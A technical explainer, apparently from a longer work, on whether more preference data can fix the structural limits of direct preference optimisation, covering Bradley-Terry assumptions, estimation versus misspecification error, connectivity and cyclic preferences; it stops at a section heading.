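# Whether More Preference Data Can Overcome the Structural Limits of Direct Preference Optimisation

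## How direct preference optimisation learns from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a large language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label for which response is better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers were then using to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

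DPO is a form of supervised learning, so gathering more comparisons is an obvious way to improve a model that performs poorly. More comparisons help with some errors, but not with those caused by what DPO assumes about preferences and about the model. Distinguishing the two kinds of error requires knowing what DPO fits.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's customer guide to fine-tuning its models with this method, gives an example in which the prompt is about the weather in San Francisco. The chosen response describes morning cloud giving way to sun and gives the day's high and low temperatures, while the rejected response says only that it is not particularly cold. The pair does not include a grade for either response or a measure of how much better the chosen one is.

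In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reference policy generates both responses and human labellers pick the one they prefer. A policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the fixed starting model, usually after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers).

Developers still used DPO widely in 2025 and 2026, but they had automated much of the labelling. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3, with a dataset covering 200,000 prompts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, so the labels were based only on the assumption that the larger model answers better. The developers of the Swiss model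 Apertus did more checking. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), 24 models of very different sizes supplied responses, and an AI judge scored each from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one, gave 245,898 pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 pairs. A reward model scored the writing examples, while people built and annotated the instruction-following pairs by hand.

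*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, also uses DPO after supervised fine-tuning, with a separate dataset for each of its two model sizes. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which collects Meta's public statements about Llama 4, lists a "lightweight" DPO step at the end of post-training.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from such labels, a method needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quantity. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, here a reward, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of preferring one response to the other:

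$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ equal the score gap, so a gap of zero gives even odds. For a gap of 0.85, $e^{-0.85}$ is about 0.427 and $1/1.427$ is about 0.70, so the model predicts that the better response wins about 70 comparisons in 100. In chess, the same gap would be roughly 148 Elo points.

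The model's predictions depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every one of those scores changes no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal their absolute level. The differences must also add up. If response A scores 0.85 higher than B, and B scores 0.5 higher than C, then A must score 1.35 higher than C, which means the model predicts that A will beat C about 79 times in 100. It makes that prediction even if nobody has compared A with C, and people's actual choices may not agree with it.

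### The objective DPO shares with two-stage RLHF

The older procedure, two-stage RLHF, uses the Bradley-Terry model explicitly. In the first stage, the developer trains a separate reward model to give chosen responses higher numerical scores than rejected ones. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the second stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

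Left to itself, the second stage would chase high scores into regions of text where the reward model has seen no data and its scores mean little. So the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

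Two-stage RLHF takes a lot of computation. The model must generate fresh responses throughout training, and the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs another network to estimate the expected reward (Liu, Fang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Newer algorithms drop that network. Some developers still think RLHF is worth the extra computation. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training a model for chat and human preferences mainly by RLHF, with a reward model that compares each response against a fixed response from another developer's model.

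### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Put the reward inside the KL term and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines a policy

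$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

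Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the reward gap is 0.85. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy produces the better response 70% of the time, matching the rate at which people prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the odds become $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,900 to one. The optimal policy then almost never produces the other response, even though three in ten labellers prefer it. This result follows from the objective itself, not from a flaw in how DPO optimises it.

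Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both responses in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, it cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of quantities that a language model can supply. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and fit the labels as in the first stage of RLHF. Write $\rho_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for a response's log-ratio, the log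 of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The DPO loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the response's log-ratio. The language model's own probabilities therefore replace a separate reward model. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each step then pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The push is proportional to the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong ordering of the pair, so pairs that it already orders correctly and confidently have little further effect. With $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward gap of 0.85 requires the two log-ratios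 to differ by 8.5.

Values of $\beta$ are comparable only between versions of the loss that measure the log-ratio in the same way. *Apertus 1.5* reports $\beta=25$ for one of its runs, but the loss in that run divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For a response of 250 tokens, this is equivalent to $\beta=0.1$ without the division, which is a common setting.

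The derivation assumes that preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, which cyclic preferences, for example, do not. Because it maximises over all policies $\pi$, it also assumes that the policy class can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class "tabular", since it amounts to a table with one free entry for every prompt and response. Real models are far less flexible. The largest of Mistral's models in *Ministral 3* (2026) has 14 billion parameters, while the models' vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens allows more than $10^{500}$ different responses of a hundred tokens.

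If the second assumption holds, rewriting the reward as a policy loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

### Finite data and infinite data

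A developer minimises the empirical loss, the DPO loss over the pairs actually in the dataset. Behind it stands the population loss, the average over the whole distribution from which the pairs came. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, let $p$ be the true rate at which labellers prefer $a$ and $q_\theta$ the rate that the model's implicit rewards predict. The population loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{x,a,b} w_{x,a,b}\,\big[\,p\log q_\theta+(1-p)\log(1-q_\theta)\,\big],$$

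where $w_{x,a,b}$ is the share of comparisons that concern that prompt and that pair.

When $p$ is 0.70, predicting 0.70 gives a loss of about 0.61 on the pair, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.50 and 0.76 for predicting 0.90. The loss is lowest at the true rate, but it is still well above zero there because labellers disagree. If the dataset holds only ten comparisons of this pair and eight happen to favour $a$, the empirical loss is lowest at 0.80. With ten thousand comparisons, the observed rate would almost certainly lie within two percentage points of 0.70. *Ministral 3* describes a variant that uses the two-sided form directly. A reward model estimates the probability that each response is the better one, and the loss weights both responses by these probabilities instead of treating one as the winner.

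Whoever assembles the dataset sets the weights $w$. These determine which pairs the model must predict well when it cannot predict all of them. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same way does not change the weights.

Standard DPO is offline, meaning the dataset is complete before training begins and its responses may come from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues chose this approach so that developers could reuse public datasets. If the model that wrote a dataset's responses is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice.

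Online DPO draws new pairs from the model as it trains and has a judge label them, so the comparisons change as the model does. *Ministral 3* reports that Mistral's online DPO aligned models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. In *Apertus 1.5*, offline DPO left an 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, at about 80%, while online DPO from the same starting point raised it to 86%. The two runs also used different judges and scoring criteria, so the origin of the responses may not explain the whole difference. On the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers until the developers added an offline stage before it.

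For offline DPO, "infinite data" means that the number of pairs grows without limit while the way of choosing prompts, responses and labellers stays fixed. The average empirical loss then approaches the population loss, and a training run that minimises it approaches a minimiser of the population loss. Gopalan and colleagues show that, when the labels come from a Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, this minimiser is the implicit reward, among those the policy class can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. Distance is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its share of the data. If the class can express the true reward, and the comparisons link all the responses to one another, the distance falls to zero and DPO reaches $\pi^*$, the target policy of two-stage RLHF.

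If both assumptions hold, more data leads DPO to the correct policy, $\pi^*$. Without them, DPO still converges in most cases, but not necessarily to $\pi^*$, and if no single reward underlies the comparisons, $\pi^*$ does not exist. The questions for any DPO dataset, however large, are therefore what DPO converges to as the number of pairs goes to infinity and whether that is what its developers wanted.

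## The errors that more comparisons remove

Because labellers disagree, no model can reduce the population loss to zero. A better model could remove the excess loss, which is the gap between a model's population loss and the lowest loss any predictor could reach. On a single pair, the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true preference rate and the predicted one.

### Four parts of the excess loss

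Suppose that training on $n$ comparisons stops at weights $\hat\theta$. Let $\theta_n$ be the weights that minimise the empirical loss exactly, and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise the population loss. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ be the lowest population loss for any assignment of scores to responses, whether or not the language model could express it. Finally, let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest population loss for any predictor at all, including one that treats every pair separately. The excess loss then splits exactly into four parts:

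$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*=\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\theta_n)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}}_{\text{policy class}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}-\mathcal{L}^*}_{\text{score-difference form}}$$

Optimisation error arises when training does not reach the minimum of the empirical loss. It can be negative, because a run that stops early sometimes predicts new comparisons better than the exact minimiser would. Estimation error arises because $\theta_n$ fits chance patterns in a finite sample. The policy-class term is the extra loss from a language model too restricted to express the best scores. The last term is the extra loss from using scores at all, and it is positive when, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to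 A. Neither of the last two terms contains $\hat\theta$ or $\theta_n$, so neither depends on the size of the dataset.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a bound with the same four parts. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\;\le\; A+\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}+8\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

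Here $A$ shrinks as the network grows, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error on the empirical loss. The triangle-curl $\mathcal{I}$ is the average squared amount by which preference log-odds fail to sum to zero around three responses. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how closely the model class can fit $n$ random coin flips, and for a fixed class it usually falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $M$ depends on the range of scores the model can give.

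The bound is loose. If scores lie between −2 and 2, which lets the model predict rates up to about 98%, $M$ is about 4. At 95% confidence, the term with the square root is then 0.11 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.011 for a million, while a model that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69. The proof is for networks simpler than a language model, with scores clipped to a fixed range, and it assumes that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The Olmo 3 dataset does not meet that condition, because one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which terms contain $n$ than for predicting the error of a particular model.

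More comparisons can still reduce the policy-class term indirectly. A larger network lowers $A$ but can raise $\mathfrak{R}_n$, and extra data offsets that rise. A developer with more comparisons can therefore use a more flexible model, for instance by training all of its weights instead of a small subset. The improvement comes from changing the model, so training the same model on more data would not produce it.

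A small excess loss also keeps a model's accuracy at ordering pairs close to the best possible. Wills and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. Accuracy is therefore within ten percentage points of the best when the excess loss is 0.005, and within one point when it is 0.00005.

### Convergence to the closest model

DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, since its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed labels. The econometrician Halbert White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) that such methods still converge to a well-defined limit under misspecification, when no model in the class matches the process that produced the data. Stanford lecture notes on statistics give the core of the argument. If the data come from a distribution $g$ and the model gives them probability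 $f_\theta$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta]=\mathbb{E}_g[\log g]-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$, so the weights that maximise the left-hand side also minimise the KL divergence. As the dataset grows, the average log-likelihood approaches the left-hand side, and the weights that maximise it approach those that minimise the divergence. The full proof needs conditions, such as that only one model is closest to the truth. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the result as convergence to the best approximation to the truth, rather than to the truth.

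In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive the limit for comparisons. It is the same limit that Gopalan and colleagues describe, with the closest predicted preferences in weighted KL divergence, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar do not assume that a true reward lies behind the labels.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of pair and must predict the same rate for both. Labellers prefer the first response 90% of the time in one kind and 60% of the time in the other, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. The closest model predicts 75%, which minimises the loss but is wrong for both kinds. The fitted rate will usually lie within three percentage points of 75% with 1,000 comparisons, and within 0.3 points with 100,000. The excess loss approaches about 0.06 rather than zero. If three-quarters of the comparisons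 came from the first kind, the fitted rate would approach 82.5% instead.

A fitted estimate does not show that its model is misspecified. Shalizi notes that estimates from a misspecified model often still follow a normal distribution around their limit, so they become more precise with more data, as they would if the model were correct. White warns that the standard significance tests are invalid for misspecified models and proposes replacements.

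### One pair with many labels

Estimation error, by contrast, disappears at a predictable rate. In the earlier example, the pair has a true preference rate of 0.70, so its true score gap is about 0.85. Here we assume the model can fit any rate.

With $n$ independent labels, the share that favours the better response has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/n}$. To turn an error in the share into an error in the log-odds, divide it by $0.7\times0.3$, or 0.21. The standard error of the log-odds is therefore

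$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.21\,n}},$$

which is about 0.22 for 100 labels and 0.022 for 10,000. In terms of preference rates, a 95% interval runs from about 60% to 78% in the first case and from 69% to 71% in the second. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise.

The excess loss falls faster than the error, because it grows with the square of the error. With $n$ labels it is typically about $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 for 100 labels and 0.00005 for 10,000. If the model could not predict any rate above 60%, its excess loss on this pair would be at least 0.022 however many labels it had. That is about four times the excess loss that estimation error causes in the unrestricted model at 100 labels.

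DPO magnifies errors in the score gap when it converts the gap into response probabilities. With $\beta=0.1$, a standard error of 0.22 in the gap becomes 2.2 in the log-ratios, so the odds between the two responses could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. With 10,000 labels, that factor is about 1.24.

### Margin and connectivity

Few real datasets contain a hundred labels for the same pair, so models learn about one pair from labels on other pairs. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of the data that determine how well this works.

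The margin is the true score gap between two responses. An error in the fitted gap can change which response the model ranks higher only if the error is larger than the margin. For a pair with a preference rate of 0.70, about 27 labels bring two standard errors down to the size of the margin. At a rate of 0.52, the margin is only 0.08, and bringing two standard errors down to that size takes about 2,500 labels.

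The second is connectivity. For any two score functions in the model class, Pukdee and colleagues take the average squared difference between the gaps that the functions predict on the training pairs, and divide it by the variance of the difference between their scores on the test responses. The connectivity, $\lambda$, is the lowest such ratio across the model class. When it is small, some two functions almost agree on the training data but disagree widely elsewhere, so the training data provide little basis for choosing between them. Their bound on the mean squared error of the fitted gaps is a sampling term divided by $\lambda$, and the sampling term shrinks as $n$ grows. Under misspecification, the bound gains two terms that do not shrink as $n$ grows, one of which is also divided by $\lambda$.

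*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) covers the case in which every item has its own score. It treats each comparison as an electrical wire between two items. The main term in its bound on the error in the estimated score gap between two items is proportional to the square root of the resistance between them.

Suppose labellers have compared A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but have never compared A with C. If both preference rates are 0.70, the estimated gap in Bradley-Terry score within each pair has a standard error of 0.22. The variances of the two estimates add, like resistances in series, so the standard error of the gap between A and C is $\sqrt2\times0.22$, or 0.31. Raising the number of A–B comparisons to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.22, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 comparisons of B with C. From there,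 another 100 comparisons of B with C would reduce the error more than another million of A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, extra comparisons never increase the variance of the estimated gap between any two items, just as adding a wire to a circuit never increases the resistance between two points.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both properties on synthetic data with 16 items, each represented by 128 random numbers. They used a small neural network to generate the true scores and trained another network of the same design on comparisons. To isolate the effect of the margin, they made a second set of scores with the same ranking but evenly spaced values. The network ranked items more accurately when it learned from the evenly spaced scores. This advantage was greatest for the pairs with the smallest original margins, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

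In another experiment, Pukdee and colleagues varied the quality of the rejected responses from very poor to very good. Both extremes reduced connectivity, and low connectivity went with low accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped when margins were large but not when they were small. The networks had the correct design for the task, so the experiments concern only estimation error. Pukdee and colleagues also point out that in practice nobody knows the true scores, which makes the margin hard to measure or increase.

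### When DPO needs more comparisons than a reward model

DPO can need more data than a separate reward model even when both could represent the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove this for an artificial task in which a response consists of two tokens. Each token has $d$ numerical features, but the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of its features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A reward model for the first token therefore needs only $k$ non-zero weights.

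A policy has to choose the first token before the second, so the best probability for a first token depends on its own reward and on the rewards of the second tokens likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues construct the features so that the influence of the second tokens involves all $d$ features of the first token. The policy that maximises the sparse reward is therefore not sparse itself, and DPO has to estimate $d$ weights where the reward model estimates $k$.

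Shi and colleagues measure error as the mean squared difference between the true and fitted reward gaps in the dataset. A reward model restricted to $k$ non-zero weights has an error of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is of order $d/n$, and no other way of fitting the same policy achieves a lower order of error once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, ignoring logarithms. They cite earlier work in which a reward model needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, $k\log d$ is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many comparisons for the same error, if the unknown constants are similar.

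This is a difference in estimation error, so more data does remove it. Its size also depends on how the developer fits the reward model. Finding the best $k$ weights exactly is computationally hard in general. An efficient alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but Shi and colleagues prove only that its error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With the same $d$ and $k$ and a million comparisons, that guarantee is about 0.019, while DPO's error is of order 0.001. So in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies, the theorem does not show that the efficient method beats DPO, although the method may do better than its guarantee. The proof does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens. In a simpler model, where the features describe the whole response, DPO and reward learning need the same amount of data.

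Shi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a real language model, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer, and reduced each training set to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and turned another into a reward model by replacing its token-prediction layer with a single linear output. Both reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model learned both kinds of preference better than DPO did.

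That result agrees with the theory's prediction about sample size, but it does not test the explanation, because the reward model had no sparsity constraint and the two models differed in their output layers as well as in what they had to learn. The model is also small by current standards, and the largest training set has far fewer pairs than the hundreds of thousands in recent DPO datasets.

### Pairs labelled only once

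With few labels, DPO can also become far too confident. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain why the KL penalty does not prevent this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another, but the dataset contains a single label, for the more popular response. The observed preference rate is then 100%, and the loss on the pair, $-\log\sigma$ of the implicit reward gap, keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

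At a reward gap of 3 between the two responses, the model predicts the label with 95% probability, and at 5.3 with 99.5%. With $\beta=0.1$, these gaps multiply the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about $10^{13}$ and $10^{23}$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the factor for a given gap but doesn't limit the gap. The policy that minimises the empirical loss therefore gives the rejected response zero probability for every value of $\beta$. The KL penalty in the original objective controls the distance from the reference policy only while rewards are finite.

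The same thing can happen with more than two responses. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Lester Ford, which says that the fitted scores are finite and unique exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. This condition fails if any response has never won or never lost. Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses on one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged to always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried. If C had beaten A instead, each response would have had one win and one loss, and the fit would have given all three the same score.

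Azar and colleagues expect real data to contain many responses that never win a comparison, because there are so many possible responses that most appear at most once. Their experiment trained a policy with only three parameters until it converged. A language model usually makes far fewer passes over its data, and its weights are shared between pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the gap. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early also helps. They suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model. They also propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation, that keeps the gap finite.

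Repeated labels solve the problem if people disagree. When 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels are unanimous 52% of the time, but 20 labels are unanimous about 1% of the time. Once one label differs from the rest, the best-fitting gap for the pair is finite, and further labels bring it towards the true log-odds of 1.39.

If everyone prefers the same response, however, every new label agrees with the last. The population loss then has no minimum at a finite gap, and unlimited data leads to the same extreme policy as a single label. A developer may be content never to produce a response that everyone rejects, but $\beta$ no longer controls the distance from the reference policy as intended. Automated labelling makes fully consistent labels more likely. In the Olmo 3 dataset, for instance, the label depends only on which model wrote each response, so relabelling the same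 pair would always give the same answer.

### What "more data" can mean

The argument that more data reduces only estimation error assumes that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the old ones. In practice, most ways of enlarging a dataset also change that distribution.

| What the developer adds | Effect on estimation | Effect on what DPO converges to |
|---|---|---|
| More labels on the same pairs | Makes each pair's observed rate more accurate, and the gap finite if labellers disagree | None, if all pairs gain labels in proportion |
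| New pairs of existing responses | Links responses more closely, which makes score gaps more accurate | Can change it, because the new pairs take some of the weight |
| New prompts | Improves whatever the model learns across prompts | None if they come from the same source as the old prompts, but new topics can change it |
| Responses from other models | Provides evidence about responses that the dataset lacked | Can change it |
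| Responses from the current policy | Provides evidence about what the model now writes | Can change it repeatedly as the policy changes |
| Labels tied to a known annotator | None beyond that of ordinary labels | None under the standard loss, which ignores who gave a label |

If a true reward exists and the policy class can express it, the choice of comparisons affects only the speed of learning, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. Under misspecification, the choice also determines which model is closest. In the earlier example with two kinds of pair, changing their proportions moved the limit from 75% to 82.5%. Adding more comparisons in the old proportions could not have moved it. The new limit was closer to the truth for one kind of pair and further from it for the other.

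Developers also have to choose between repetition and variety. With a budget of 10,000 labels, they could label 100 pairs 100 times each. This gives a standard error of about 0.22 for pairs with a preference rate of 0.70, but the model learns about only 100 pairs. They could instead label 10,000 different pairs once each, but every observed rate is then zero or one. A model that cannot memorise individual pairs will average over similar ones, which has much the same effect as repeating labels. A model with billions of weights may be able to fit each label separately, and the gaps can then grow in the way Azar and colleagues describe. The Apertus 1.5 dataset is an example of variety, with one pair for each prompt.

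Recording who gave each label takes little effort and does not change the standard DPO fit. If the same people label a pair more than once, or label many similar pairs, a developer can use these records to tell whether a 70% preference rate means that everyone is unsure or that seven people in ten are certain and the other three are certain of the opposite.

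## Preferences that no single score can represent

Part of DPO's excess loss arises because the method gives each response a single score. Whatever scores three responses have, the gaps between them cancel on the way round:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+(r_3-r_1)=0.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. For any three responses A, B and C, the gaps for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Scores can therefore reproduce people's actual preferences only if the log-odds of those preferences also sum to zero for every such triple, and human preferences need not meet this condition.

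### The sum around a triangle

The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Write $f(y,y')$ for the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$, so that $f(y',y)=-f(y,y')$, and suppose that the log-odds sum to zero around every three responses. Pick any response $y_0$ and give each response $y$ the score $s(y)=f(y,y_0)$. For the three responses $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$, the condition is

$$f(y,y')+f(y',y_0)+f(y_0,y)=0,$$

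which rearranges to $f(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$. These scores reproduce every preference rate, so there is no need to check loops of four or more responses.

Suppose labellers vote independently on A against B, B against C and C against A. If each option wins once, the votes form a cycle, which can run in either direction. The triangle sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the two directions' probabilities. A Bradley-Terry model makes this sum zero, so it predicts some cycles among individual votes, but equally many in each direction.

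Wills and colleagues turn the condition into a measure of how badly a set of preferences fails it. Their triangle-curl is

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Squaring stops positive and negative sums from cancelling. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits, leaving aside pairs that have no chance of appearing in the data.

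### From curl to loss

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores $s^*$ are those whose differences come closest to the true log-odds in squared error. Each response's score is its average log-odds of being preferred to a randomly drawn response. Wills and colleagues show that the remaining squared error is exactly $\mathcal{I}/3$.

Turning this error into a loss requires the curvature of the logistic loss, which is $q(1-q)$ at a predicted rate $q$ and so never exceeds 1/4. An error in the log-odds therefore costs at most one-eighth of its square. For a model that can express the scores in some set $\mathcal{S}$, this gives

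$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(s)-\mathcal{L}^*\;\le\;\tfrac18\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal{I},$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the gap between the scores that $s$ gives to the two responses in a pair. The first term measures how far the model falls short of expressing $s^*$, and a large enough network can make it as small as desired. The second depends only on the preferences and on which responses the dataset compares.

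An upper bound alone leaves open whether the loss could fall to zero anyway. The lower bound rules this out, under stronger assumptions. If every true preference rate and every rate the model can predict lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I}\;\le\;\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(s)-\mathcal{L}^*.$$

The boundedness assumption greatly weakens the bound. To satisfy it for neural networks, Wills and colleagues clip scores to the range from $-B$ to $B$ and assume that no true rate comes too close to 0 or 1. With $B=2$, $\delta$ must be below 0.018, and the guaranteed floor is only about 0.00005 times the triangle-curl. The bound then proves that a floor exists but gives almost no information about how high it is. Both bounds also exclude pairs on which everyone agrees, because the log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite.

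The finite-sample theorem, quoted earlier for its four-part form, adds estimation error to the upper bound. Its terms respond differently to data and to network size:

| Term in the bound | More comparisons | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Score approximation, $A$ | No effect | Falls |
| Triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}/24$ | No effect | No effect |
| Complexity, $8\,\mathfrak{R}_n$ | Falls | Can rise |
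| Sampling, $2M\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/2n}$ | Falls | No effect |

In this theory, a larger network removes the error in expressing $s^*$, but slowly. The approximation term is proportional to $(L_0N_0)^{-4\beta/d}$, where $L_0$ and $N_0$ control the network's depth and width, and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Here $\beta$ is an exponent between 0 and 1 that describes how smoothly $s^*$ varies, not DPO's penalty. Even with the smoothest setting, $\beta=1$, and only 100 input dimensions, doubling both $L_0$ and $N_0$ reduces the term by about 5%.

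### A cycle at two-thirds

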